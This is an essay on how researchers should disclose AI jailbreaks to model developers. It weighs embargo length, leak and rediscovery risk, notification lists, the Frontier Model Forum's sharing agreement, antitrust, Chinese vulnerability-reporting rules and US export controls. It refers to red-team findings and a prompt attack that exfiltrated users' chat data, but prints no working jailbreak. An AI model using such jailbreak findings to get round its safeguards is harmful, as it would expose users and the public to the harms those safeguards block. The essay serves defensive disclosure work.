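Attackers had ready-made tools on 23 July, and CERT confirmed real attacks on 30 July. Faber found that 62% of the servers he studied were vulnerable when the patches came out, and only about 10% more were safe after a week. He concluded that the long private phase had added minimal risk, while the early disclosure had led to attacks before everyone could patch. An AI company can avoid this patching delay by changing its own filter, but companies that run their own copies of an open-weight model face it as the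 DNS operators did.

### KRACK: when a longer list means a longer wait

In 2017 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef found a weakness, known as KRACK, in WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. In mid-July he warned the vendors whose products he had tested, including the developers of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, whom he told on 15 July.

*OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* (Cuza, 2017) quotes Vanhoef's account, in which OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, objected to the wait. De Raadt said that having to "sit on it for a month" is very discouraging for a volunteer who has written a fix. Vanhoef compromised and let OpenBSD patch silently, without explaining what the change was for.

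The plan at that point was to publish around the end of August. But Vanhoef had realized that the weakness was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so it affected far more products than he had tested. CERT/CC sent a broad warning to vendors on 28 August, and publication moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, 47 days before the public announcement. Some people criticized OpenBSD for breaking the embargo, but Fichtner (2017) pointed out in the same mailing list discussion that the patch came out at the originally agreed time.

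During those 47 days, anyone comparing OpenBSD's old and new code might have worked out the weakness. OpenBSD had done what Vanhoef allowed, so p doesn't capture this risk if it means only the chance that a recipient breaks a promise. The risk arose because vendors were added to the list and the embargo had to last until they were ready. Adding a slow recipient lengthens the embargo, which increases the risk from everyone who already knows.

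CERT/CC recommends short embargoes as a more reliable way to prevent leaks than limiting the number of participants, but warns that rushing can lead to incomplete patches. A researcher with a jailbreak can apply this by setting a publication date in the first message and not moving it when recipients are added later.

### What the linux-distros list does differently

The linux-distros list limits leak risk by restricting both its membership and its embargoes. Its predecessor, vendor-sec, also admitted individual volunteers and some major software projects. In *independent volunteers on distros list*, Solar Designer (2017) explains that he named the new list after distributions to draw a clearer line and avoid a slippery slope. Outside projects are copied on messages when needed but don't become members. This roughly matches the marginal rule, since the permanent members are the ones who deliver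 fixes to users.

The list allows embargoes of up to 14 days, though some run longer. Openwall (2026), which publishes the list's records, counts 139 reports from January to October 2026, with an average embargo of 8.6 days and a median of 6.7. Reports have become much more frequent, up from 57 in all of 2024 (Openwall, 2024) and 79 in Openwall's 2025 record.

Five of the 139 embargoes (3.6%) appear to have ended early, judging by their planned and actual dates. Openwall doesn't give a cause for most of them, but outsiders who had read public code caused at least two of the early endings. Even if members had caused all five, the rate would be far below the 18% that the formula predicts for ten recipients at 2% each. So 2% per recipient looks too high for this group when embargoes last about a week.

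The comparison changes for longer embargoes. The 139 embargoes lasted about 1,200 days in total, so one ended early for roughly every 240 days of secrecy. At that rate, a 50-day embargo like the longest in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak case would have a 19% chance of ending early, and a 90-day embargo a 31% chance. These figures are rough because only five embargoes ended early and Linux flaws may leak at a different rate from jailbreaks.

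Members of the list don't always get the full 14 days. The developers of BIND, a widely used DNS server, told the list about flaws six times in this period, each time between one and two days before publication. OpenSSL, which makes encryption software, gave almost exactly 14 days' notice all five times. None of the eleven embargoes ended early, so this sample is too small to show whether BIND's shorter notice made it safer. Shorter notice does leave much less time for a leak, and it works if recipients only have to package a finished fix, but a company that has to build its own classifier needs longer.

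These records don't include leaks that nobody noticed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, thinks all early-notice lists "are leaks and should be considered public" (Greg KH, 2023). He argues that governments would not allow such lists for widely used software if they didn't leak. Solar Designer replied that this was hard to reconcile with Kroah-Hartman's opposition to publishing everything discussed on private lists.

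Kroah-Hartman's argument is a suspicion without a documented case, but the 3.6% figure would miss someone who quietly passes a flaw to an intelligence agency or a criminal group, because that doesn't end the embargo. With jailbreaks, labs can partly check for this by searching stored conversations for the prompt, though they can't see its use on downloaded models.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

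A published fix can reveal a flaw even if every recipient keeps it secret. The security company Qualys reported a flaw in the Linux kernel to the kernel's developers on 11 May 2026. The developers published the fix three days later, since the kernel's code is public, and Qualys then told the linux-distros mailing list. According to Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), an independent exploit based on the fix appeared a short time later.

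Qualys had planned to publish on 20 May, but the embargo on the linux-distros mailing list lasted less than three and a half hours. The company's first public notice, *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026), mentions that another developer had proposed a patch for the same problem in 2020. That proposal had been public for more than five years before anyone is known to have used it to write an exploit.

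A similar sequence a week earlier looked much more like a leak from the list. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a pair of kernel flaws called Dirty Frag on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the mailing list for Linux networking developers. On 7 May he gave the details to the private linux-distros list, with publication planned for 12 May, and an outsider published one of the flaws that day, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Openwall's timestamps show that Kim announced the flaws publicly only four hours after he wrote to the private list.

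At the time, the Linux news site LWN couldn't tell how the outsider had come to publish early. The outsider, who goes by Trevor, later told iTNews that he had found the flaw in a public code change and hadn't known about the embargo (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). If his account is right, anyone who blamed a member of linux-distros based on timing alone would have been wrong. A researcher who finds their jailbreak online shortly after warning ten companies should likewise not assume that one of them leaked it.

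Jailbreak fixes are usually harder to see than software patches. A lab that updates a classifier on its own servers doesn't publish the change, and an attacker notices only that some prompts have stopped working, which mostly helps someone who already had a working prompt. An open-weight developer that publishes a new filter before the embargo ends reveals more, because attackers can download it and compare what it blocks with what the old one blocked. Working out the jailbreak this way would probably be harder than finding a software flaw from a code change, but the comparison would narrow the search. That is another reason to hold such a filter until publication day.

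### When someone else finds the same jailbreak

An embargo is less useful if other people are likely to find the jailbreak anyway. According to iTNews, Kroah-Hartman has said that different groups now report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. When a researcher has used a language model to find a flaw, Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, is tempted to assume that others can easily find it too and to give up on an embargo altogether.

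The developer Greg Dahlman disagreed with part of this. He doubted that discussing an embargoed flaw with a language model would reveal it to other users during the embargo, because embargoes of up to 14 days are much shorter than the time it takes to train a new model. He thought the real problem was that AI had made flaws much easier to find without speeding up fixes as much. Shortening embargoes doesn't solve that. Jailbreaks can have the same problem, since automated tools search for them while companies still have to check every new filter for false refusals.

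If there is a 5% chance each week that someone else publishes the jailbreak, extending the embargo from 50 days to 90 would give companies more time to prepare but lower the chance that it stays secret throughout from about 70% to about 51%. The actual rate for jailbreaks is unknown, and any count of rediscoveries would miss people who find one and use it privately.

Rediscovery also changes the marginal rule, because a leak does less additional harm if the jailbreak would have come out anyway. The expected harm from a leak becomes p·q·L, where q is the chance that the secret would otherwise have lasted. For the small provider with a share of 0.005, sending the full prompt is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.21, meaning someone else is almost 80% likely to publish the jailbreak before the embargo ends. But the provider might then not have time to build a fix, which would lower f and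 require an even lower q.

The chance of rediscovery probably depends on which models are affected. FAR.AI's tests showed that a new universal jailbreak is easy to find on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a long embargo protects little if a jailbreak works only on models like these. It is harder to find a substitute for one that also works on the best-defended models, so there is more value in keeping it secret for a few more weeks and sharing the full prompt with only a few recipients.

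## Does a short list favor the largest companies?

The fewer companies a researcher shares the full prompt with, the more the choice of companies matters. A company that hears early can build its filter in private and announce on publication day that its customers were already safe. A smaller rival that learns of the jailbreak from the news starts work that morning and spends the week answering worried customers. Attackers may also move to the smaller company's service because the others have blocked the prompt. If the same large companies always hear early, the smaller ones are at a disadvantage each time.

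Published test results can add to the advantage. Suppose a researcher warns one lab in June, the lab blocks the jailbreak in July, and the researcher runs the tests for the paper in August. The paper then shows a 0% success rate for that lab and perhaps 80% for a company that got no warning, although both started with the same weakness. The researcher can avoid this by publishing the success rates measured before warning any company, with the date of each test, and reporting the fixes separately.

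The largest companies have the most users, so warning them protects the most people. This is the usual defense of a short list, and it is a good reason to include those companies, but it doesn't justify leaving off a smaller company when warning it would also prevent more harm than it risks. In practice, lists don't always follow the number of users, as happened with two well-known software flaws.

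### Heartbleed, 2014

OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2014 Neel Mehta of Google's security team found that anyone could make a server running a recent version send back pieces of its memory, which might contain passwords or the site's encryption keys. The flaw became known as Heartbleed. Google's engineers had a patch by 21 March and began fixing Google's own servers. Google told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April.

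Mark Cox, one of those developers, soon published a timeline. According to Cox, Google said it had already warned some infrastructure providers under embargo, but OpenSSL never learned which ones. The developers planned to publish on 9 April. Then the Finnish security company Codenomicon found the same flaw independently, and its report reached OpenSSL on 7 April through Finland's national cybersecurity center. The developers published that day because a second discovery made a leak more likely.

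Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other companies' websites, announced the same day that it had fixed the flaw the week before. Its much larger competitor Akamai had also patched early, and so had Facebook. Yahoo, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business apparently learned of the flaw when everyone else did. Within a day, security researchers showed they could read Yahoo users' passwords. Someone also used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency before the agency had fixed it.

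Google's list didn't simply favor the largest companies, since Cloudflare was young and far smaller than Amazon or Cisco. Personal connections probably mattered more than size, but nobody outside Google can check because Google didn't publish its reasons or its list.

The Linux distributions were warned more openly. Hours before publication, Red Hat told the private linux-distros list that a serious OpenSSL flaw was coming and offered the details to any member who asked. The offer was the same for members of every size, but it favored those whose staff happened to be reading email that morning. SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and the small Russian distribution ALT Linux replied in time, while Ubuntu, one of the most widely used distributions, replied too late.

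### Meltdown and Spectre, 2018

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in how modern processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. A program could use them to read other programs' memory. The flaws were especially serious for cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on one machine. Jann Horn, of Google's Project Zero security team, reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found them independently. Google normally publishes after 90 days. AMD later told Congress that Google had extended the deadline twice, to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January.

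The embargo ended a week early. Linux developers had been rushing an unusually large change into the public kernel code, and outsiders began to guess why. On 2 January the technology news site The Register reported that Intel processors had a serious design flaw, and the companies published the next day. By then the chipmakers had known for 216 days.

Amazon announced on 3 January that all but a small percentage of its cloud machines were already protected. Google and Microsoft made similar announcements. Joyent, a smaller cloud company owned by Samsung, had heard nothing in advance, and its technology chief complained that others had enjoyed a six-month head start. Several smaller providers, including Packet and Scaleway, set up a chat channel where competitors shared what they found out.

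The free operating systems also received uneven notice. FreeBSD's security team heard in late December, and OpenBSD didn't hear at all. The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman later criticized Intel for dealing with Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical separately and forbidding them to talk to one another. Debian, which runs on many servers, was not included in the embargo.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late January 2018 that Intel had told some large customers about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already written to seven companies (Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft) with questions about the embargo. Intel replied that it hadn't informed the government because it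 had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Google said it had left the decision about informing the government to the chipmakers.

The complaint about size fits this case much better than it fits Heartbleed. Intel told its big customers early, including the biggest cloud companies. Smaller providers ran the same processors and could have installed the same fixes. Still, the harm to them seems to have been frantic work and embarrassment rather than break-ins, since no large attack using the flaws is known. There is also no good public evidence on how many customers, if any, switched to the companies that had known early.

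A company got on either list if the finder or the chipmaker already dealt with it. Neither list came from a published rule, and the companies left out had no way to apply.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI has a standing version of the short list in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that began in 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share safety information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers flaws in models (with jailbreaks as the first example), threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. Only members can take part. Before the agreement, the Forum had already arranged for researchers at other member firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic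 was publishing.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving defenses against known attacks, testing models and preparing for incidents. Warning a company outside the Forum isn't one of them, and the entry on finding and fixing vulnerabilities covers only "an organization's own systems". A member that receives a jailbreak from another member therefore probably can't forward it to Mistral or SpaceXAI, even if it knows their models are affected.

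A report to OpenAI will reach at most five other companies, so a researcher shouldn't assume it will reach everyone who needs it. If the researcher found the jailbreak in a bounty program that forbids telling anyone else, those five may be the only other companies that ever hear about it.

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, "starting with other frontier AI companies" (the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). There is no public sign that it has done so. The May brief still described sharing among the six members and work to expand it. In June Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee about the agreement and also counted six members (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page named no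 outside participant in late June, and its *Publications* page listed no newer update on sharing as of 10 September. A confidential pilot could be under way, but there is no published way for a company to apply to join.

### The case for keeping it narrow

The Forum's main argument is that companies share embarrassing information with one another only if they trust that it won't lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a competitor's advertisement. Staff at six firms with a signed agreement can get to know one another, which is much harder with sixty firms.

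The Forum also wants members to receive only information they can act on. Its brief warns that under a vague mandate, participants can get too many reports without context, while the people who most need a warning don't get one because nobody is responsible for telling them. The Forum chose the six because they are at the frontier of development and work directly on technical defenses. Keeping the group small also limits the risk of a leak.

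The Forum reports that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and made concrete safety improvements as a result. It gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members share each year or how soon after finding them.

Much of this argument supports limiting what members share, which the Forum could do with more members. A channel that carries only jailbreaks for biological and cyber harm would be just as focused with twelve companies as with six. Concerns about trust and leaks are the only reasons to keep the membership small, and they aren't evidence that these six companies are more trustworthy than, say, Cohere.

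Forum membership also doesn't track how strong a company's safeguards are. The two weakest models in FAR.AI's tests came from SpaceXAI, a non-member, and Google, a member. So joining doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, but one of the two companies with the most to learn has no access. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest frontier models people can reach. If that's right, adding a seventh member could help more than telling the best-defended of the six.

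The list may be less narrow than it looks, because Microsoft and Amazon also host other companies' models. A warning shared in the Forum might protect people who use Mistral's models through Azure, but it wouldn't protect those who use Mistral's own service.

Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story published by Hindustan Times in April 2026, described how the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors who train imitation models on their models' answers. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials put the lost profit at billions of dollars a year. The copying is also a safety concern, because an imitation may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But outsiders have some reason to suspect that a channel run by the market leaders will serve the leaders'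 interests when safety and profit coincide.

In November the Forum published a draft scale that any company can use to rate jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum wants the scale to become a standard across companies and is taking comments until 21 December. The scale's four questions, each worth zero to three points, are much the same as those in Anthropic's earlier draft. The score for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities limits the whole rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating.

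That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a poor way to decide whom to warn. Small companies are more likely to offer less capable models, which will tend to get low ratings. Like Anthropic's draft, the scale also leaves out how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. A researcher should use the rating from the most capable affected model for the jailbreak as a whole, then decide separately whether to warn each company.

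Broader bodies have their own gaps. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation, which now runs the Open Secure AI Alliance, is still vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants. The alliance also lacks four of the Forum's six members. Microsoft belongs to both groups, so it might be able to connect them if the Forum's rules allowed it. Meanwhile, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relays a report, which she hadn't independently verified, that the three companies plan another small group, a self-regulatory body that would set standards for testing and incident reporting.

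### Does antitrust law require a short list?

Private exchanges of information between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects, but they judge most exchanges of information by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

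Sharing security information does well under this test. In April 2014, three days after Heartbleed became public, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint policy statement on such sharing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis from October 2026, summarizes the statement as saying that well-designed sharing of technical threat information, such as attack signatures or defensive measures, is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That assurance does not extend to sharing information about prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans.

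A jailbreak prompt and the classifier data that blocks it look much more like an attack signature than a price list. Information about dangerous capabilities, the Forum's third category, is more competitively sensitive, because what a company's unreleased model can do is commercially valuable. According to the analysis, the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. A company that gets a jailbreak warning can keep its antitrust risk low by sharing the prompt and the fix, and deciding alone what to do with its products.

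In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Exchanging jailbreaks is a much weaker target for such a lawsuit, because it doesn't reduce what customers can buy, apart from causing some extra refusals.

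Officials seem to agree that existing law allows security cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has invited labs with specific concerns to a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, says genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption. OpenAI's policy chief has said the company needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

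Others still want more certainty. Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for information on cyber and biological threats, among other things.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson is wary of antitrust exemptions. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that incumbents would use the rules to keep rivals out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the dispute concerns a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Smaller technology companies have raised a similar worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

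Antitrust law gives companies a reason to limit what they share but almost no reason to limit who receives it. If anything, it favors a longer list. The law firm advises companies to check whether their cooperation shuts others out. The Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that excluding a competitor from a joint venture isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something rivals need in order to compete. A warning about one jailbreak probably isn't something rivals need in that sense, especially if the finder can still tell others. Years of shared jailbreak data and finished defenses might be a harder case, and no court has considered it.

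### The 2015 information-sharing law

Congress went further than the 2014 statement in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law, and it protects them from some lawsuits. Price fixing and exchanges about future competitive plans stay illegal.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as an indicator. The law's definition includes ways of defeating a security control, but it concerns threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A jailbreak that gets a model to give a recipe for a toxin does not obviously harm any of these. One that makes a model write malware is closer to the law's purpose, though the malware would endanger a future victim's system rather than the lab's.

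The law also lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again early in 2026, and Congress has since extended it through 11 December 2026 (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The House's version of the annual defense bill would renew it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In a letter dated 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep that provision (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The Senate hasn't taken up its own version of the bill since a procedural vote failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, whose committee oversees the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

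If the law lapsed again, companies could still rely on the 2014 statement, so sharing a jailbreak would remain a low antitrust risk. They would lose any protection from lawsuits that the law had given them for sharing jailbreaks. A small company without a legal department may care about that loss more than Google does.

### Criteria that don't depend on size

To avoid choosing companies by size or personal connections, a researcher can write down the conditions for a warning and apply them to every affected company, though each plausible condition still leaves out some affected companies.

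| Condition | Who can meet it | Who is still left out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the jailbreak works on a model the company offers | Any provider or host, however small | Companies whose models nobody has tested |
| Ability to act: the company can filter requests, close accounts or retrain | Hosts and resellers with an engineer available | Download stores, and providers with no staff for this |
| A working contact for jailbreak reports | A two-person company that answers its email | Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, going by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account |
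| A record of keeping embargoes | Small projects that have received warnings before | Newcomers, and anyone who was never warned |

Exposure is the fairest starting point because it depends on the jailbreak itself. For Meltdown, it would have put Joyent and other cloud providers on the list. But the list can get very long, and shortening it by number of users favors large companies again. It is better to choose the companies where a warning would make a difference. A small host with a good engineer may be more likely to qualify than a large company that doesn't act on reports sent through its forms.

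Choosing whom to warn by their ability to act favors rich companies in practice, even though the criterion sounds neutral, because they can afford more staff. The researcher can reduce this bias if a coordinator or a larger lab supplies a finished classifier with the warning.

The contact condition has the oddest effect. Going by what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found, a strict version would exclude three of the largest companies in the field, leaving their users at greater risk, while admitting any start-up with a monitored inbox. The condition would work better if it tested whether someone answers rather than whether the company has an official program. The researcher could send each affected company a short message without the prompt, then send the details to those that reply with a named contact. Red Hat did roughly this for Heartbleed, and Ubuntu's late reply suggests allowing days rather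 than hours. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could pursue the companies that don't answer.

A record of keeping embargoes is the condition most open to abuse. After OpenBSD patched KRACK early with Vanhoef's permission, he announced that he would tell it about future flaws closer to the end of the embargo, even though it had broken no promise. A researcher who uses this condition should count only broken promises, and should give newcomers a summary first.

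For most jailbreaks, the best rule seems to be telling any company that is exposed and has someone who replies and can act. Mistral, Cohere and a careful small host would then qualify on the same terms as Google. The researcher can also publish these conditions along with the jailbreak and the list of recipients, so that a company left out can see why, which Yahoo and Joyent never could. The rule would still miss the many businesses that run their own copy of an open-weight model, because the researcher doesn't know who they are.

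## Should labs in China and other countries be told?

If researchers tell every company that is exposed and able to act, several Chinese labs belong on most notification lists. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) publish open-weight models that companies around the world build on. Attackers in any country can also access DeepSeek's own service and other services that host its models.

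Weak safeguards aren't a particularly Chinese problem. In Cisco's tests of longer conversations, the two most vulnerable open models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. A Chinese lab can act on a warning in the same ways as any other open-weight developer.

CERT/CC's 2025 warning to DeepSeek is also a precedent. CERT/CC says that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsors its work, yet it saw no bar to warning a Chinese lab.

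The objections concern Chinese reporting law, American export controls, and what the Chinese government might do with an unpublished jailbreak.

### China's two-day deadline

In July 2021 three Chinese authorities (the industry ministry, the police ministry and the internet regulator) issued rules on security vulnerabilities in "network products", a term that includes hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. The full text appears, in a Google translation, in the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). Duties differ by the type of party:

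| Party in China | What it must do about a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Product provider | Check and fix it promptly, file a report with the industry ministry within two days, and tell affected users how to protect themselves |
| Network operator, such as a company running a website | Check and fix it promptly |
| Researcher | Not publish before the provider offers a fix, except through the ministries, and not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's provider |

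The two days begin when the provider learns of the flaw, so they would start with a researcher's email. The report must cover the product and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and the scope of its impact. The ministry's platform immediately passes the report to two other state bodies, and the rules also call for real-time sharing between government departments. A jailbreak that a researcher discloses privately to one lab could therefore reach several agencies within days.

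The fines are modest. According to Duan and Xie's 2021 *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, a provider that breaks the rules first gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. It is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (very roughly $7,000 to $70,000) only if it refuses to comply or the consequences are severe.

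The risk of displeasing officials probably matters more. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported the Log4j flaw to the software's maintainers abroad. Chinese media then reported that the industry ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because it hadn't told the ministry promptly, even though Alibaba hadn't written Log4j. A Chinese lab that is unsure whether it has to file a report therefore has good reason to do so.

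### Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

The rules never define "vulnerability", so it's unclear from their text whether a lab must report a jailbreak. Much depends on whether the lab counts as a provider or an operator, because only providers have to report within two days. *US-China Tech*, an analysis by the British law firm Linklaters, counts application software as a network product and almost any company with a website in China as an operator. On that reading, DeepSeek is probably a provider of its phone app and perhaps of its downloadable models, but an operator of its web chatbot.

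Lawyers don't all read it this way. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, places the two-day duty on operators. That doesn't match the translated text, but if officials apply the rules that way, Chinese companies that only host models would also have to file reports.

It is also an open question whether the output of forbidden text is a security flaw. The main international catalog of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), uses a narrow definition. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but don't fit it. NVIDIA publishes models and has an interest in keeping them out of the catalog, but the catalog's contents are roughly consistent with its view. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-48141* (2024), a listing by Spain's cybersecurity institute with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, describes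 a crafted message that let attackers take users' chat data from CodeGeeX, a coding assistant by Zhipu AI. The attack is a prompt, but it qualified for an entry because it exposed other people's data.

DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its reply to CERT/CC, where it concluded that nothing had leaked and that the report described an ordinary jailbreak. By the same reasoning, it probably had nothing to file in Beijing, and its reply doesn't mention a filing. If the supposedly leaked parameters had been real, it might have had something to file.

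The 2021 rules probably don't cover a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text, but they may well cover one that makes an AI agent hand over a user's files. Since the industry ministry can interpret its own rules and labs have reason to be cautious, a researcher should plan for the possibility that a Chinese lab might report either kind.

The rules also affect warnings from China to labs abroad. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a transferable jailbreak is allowed to tell OpenAI about the flaw in ChatGPT and Anthropic about the flaw in Claude. Telling CERT/CC would be the easiest way to warn everyone at once. But if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the rules forbid this, because CERT/CC is an overseas organization and not the provider.

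China's Foreign Ministry has defended the rules, saying they support direct reports to product providers, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal (2025)). The translated text confirms this, but the ministry's defense doesn't address the complaint about what happens to reports that providers file in China.

### Would the Chinese government use the attack during the embargo?

There is evidence that software flaws disclosed in China can reach the state. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced how China uses the flaws that companies report under its 2021 rules. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site that interviewed Cary, they found that reported flaws go on to state-sponsored hackers, who exploit them. Insurance Journal describes a second possible route, through a Chinese hacking contest called the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a fellow at the Atlantic Council,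 studied leaked chat logs and concluded that the contest was a likely source of vulnerabilities for a Chinese ministry.

No public case involves a jailbreak, and a jailbreak is less useful to a government than a software flaw. An intelligence agency can use an unknown flaw in a mail server to read other people's mail. A jailbreak only gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and a government with good engineers can already do that by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model.

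Telling a Chinese lab about a jailbreak gives away something useful only if the jailbreak also works on closed models that are better than the open ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States still has an advantage in AI, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A jailbreak that gets serious help with cyberattacks from the strongest American models would therefore be worth having. But anyone who uses it has to send it through Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. If those labs have also been warned, they can block the prompt and search their records for it, neither of which the victim of a secret software flaw can usually do.

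The rule for adding recipients can be applied here, again with invented numbers. Suppose the total expected harm is 100 units, a Chinese lab accounts for 10% of it, and a warning gives the lab an even chance of fixing its service in time. The warning then prevents 5 units of expected harm. A 2% risk of an ordinary leak adds 1.2 units, which leaves a net benefit of 3.8. Even if the lab is certain to pass the full prompt to the ministry, telling it is worthwhile as long as the government's use of the prompt would do less than 3.8 units of harm on average.

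If a jailbreak works mainly on open-weight models and weakly defended services, the government's use of it would add almost no harm, so the lab should be told. If it still gets attack code from the best American models, the harm could easily exceed 3.8, but it falls again once those models' developers have blocked the jailbreak. The amount of detail also matters, because a lab that receives a finished classifier, or a description without a working prompt, has much less to file.

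Leaving Chinese labs off the list doesn't guarantee that the ministry won't learn of the attack, either. According to Linklaters, the 2021 rules cover the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, though they don't seem to apply to companies registered abroad. If an American company sells the affected product through a subsidiary in Beijing and staff there learn of the flaw, the subsidiary may have to file a report too.

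The worry about state use applies to other governments too. A Chinese lab could fairly ask what happens to a report about its models once it reaches a coordinator sponsored by a US agency, and the British and American government AI institutes received every attack from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers notify authorities within 24 hours of learning of a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. China's rules go further because they cover flaws that nobody has used yet, and there is published evidence of where the reports end up. That justifies more care with Chinese recipients for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but not the assumption that other governments wouldn't use a useful attack.

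### American export controls

The US Export Administration Regulations control technical information as well as goods, so emailing it to a foreign company can count as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Two parts of the regulations could affect a jailbreak warning.

The 2022 rule on cybersecurity exports concerns tools and knowledge for breaking into computers. According to Linklaters, anyone subject to the regulations needs a license before disclosing a vulnerability to a Chinese entity associated with the government. Microsoft objected that companies would have to check every contact for government ties, which would discourage cooperation on security. BIS kept the requirement on national security grounds. Linklaters also says a multinational could struggle to get an American license in time to meet the Chinese two-day deadline.

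This description may be too broad. The regulations' control-list entry on technology for developing intrusion software exempts "vulnerability disclosure", defined as communicating a flaw to those responsible for fixing it. A jailbreak prompt also fits the category poorly, because it doesn't break into anyone's computer. A researcher who sends DeepSeek a jailbreak so that DeepSeek can fix it probably faces little legal risk under this rule.

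The Entity List is a more serious obstacle. It names organizations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters generally need a license to send them anything the regulations cover, even ordinary items. BIS added Zhipu AI in January 2025. The regulations define "technology" broadly enough to include information needed to repair a product. If the details of a jailbreak also count, a US researcher may need a license to warn Zhipu AI about its own model. BIS usually reviews such license applications with a presumption of denial.

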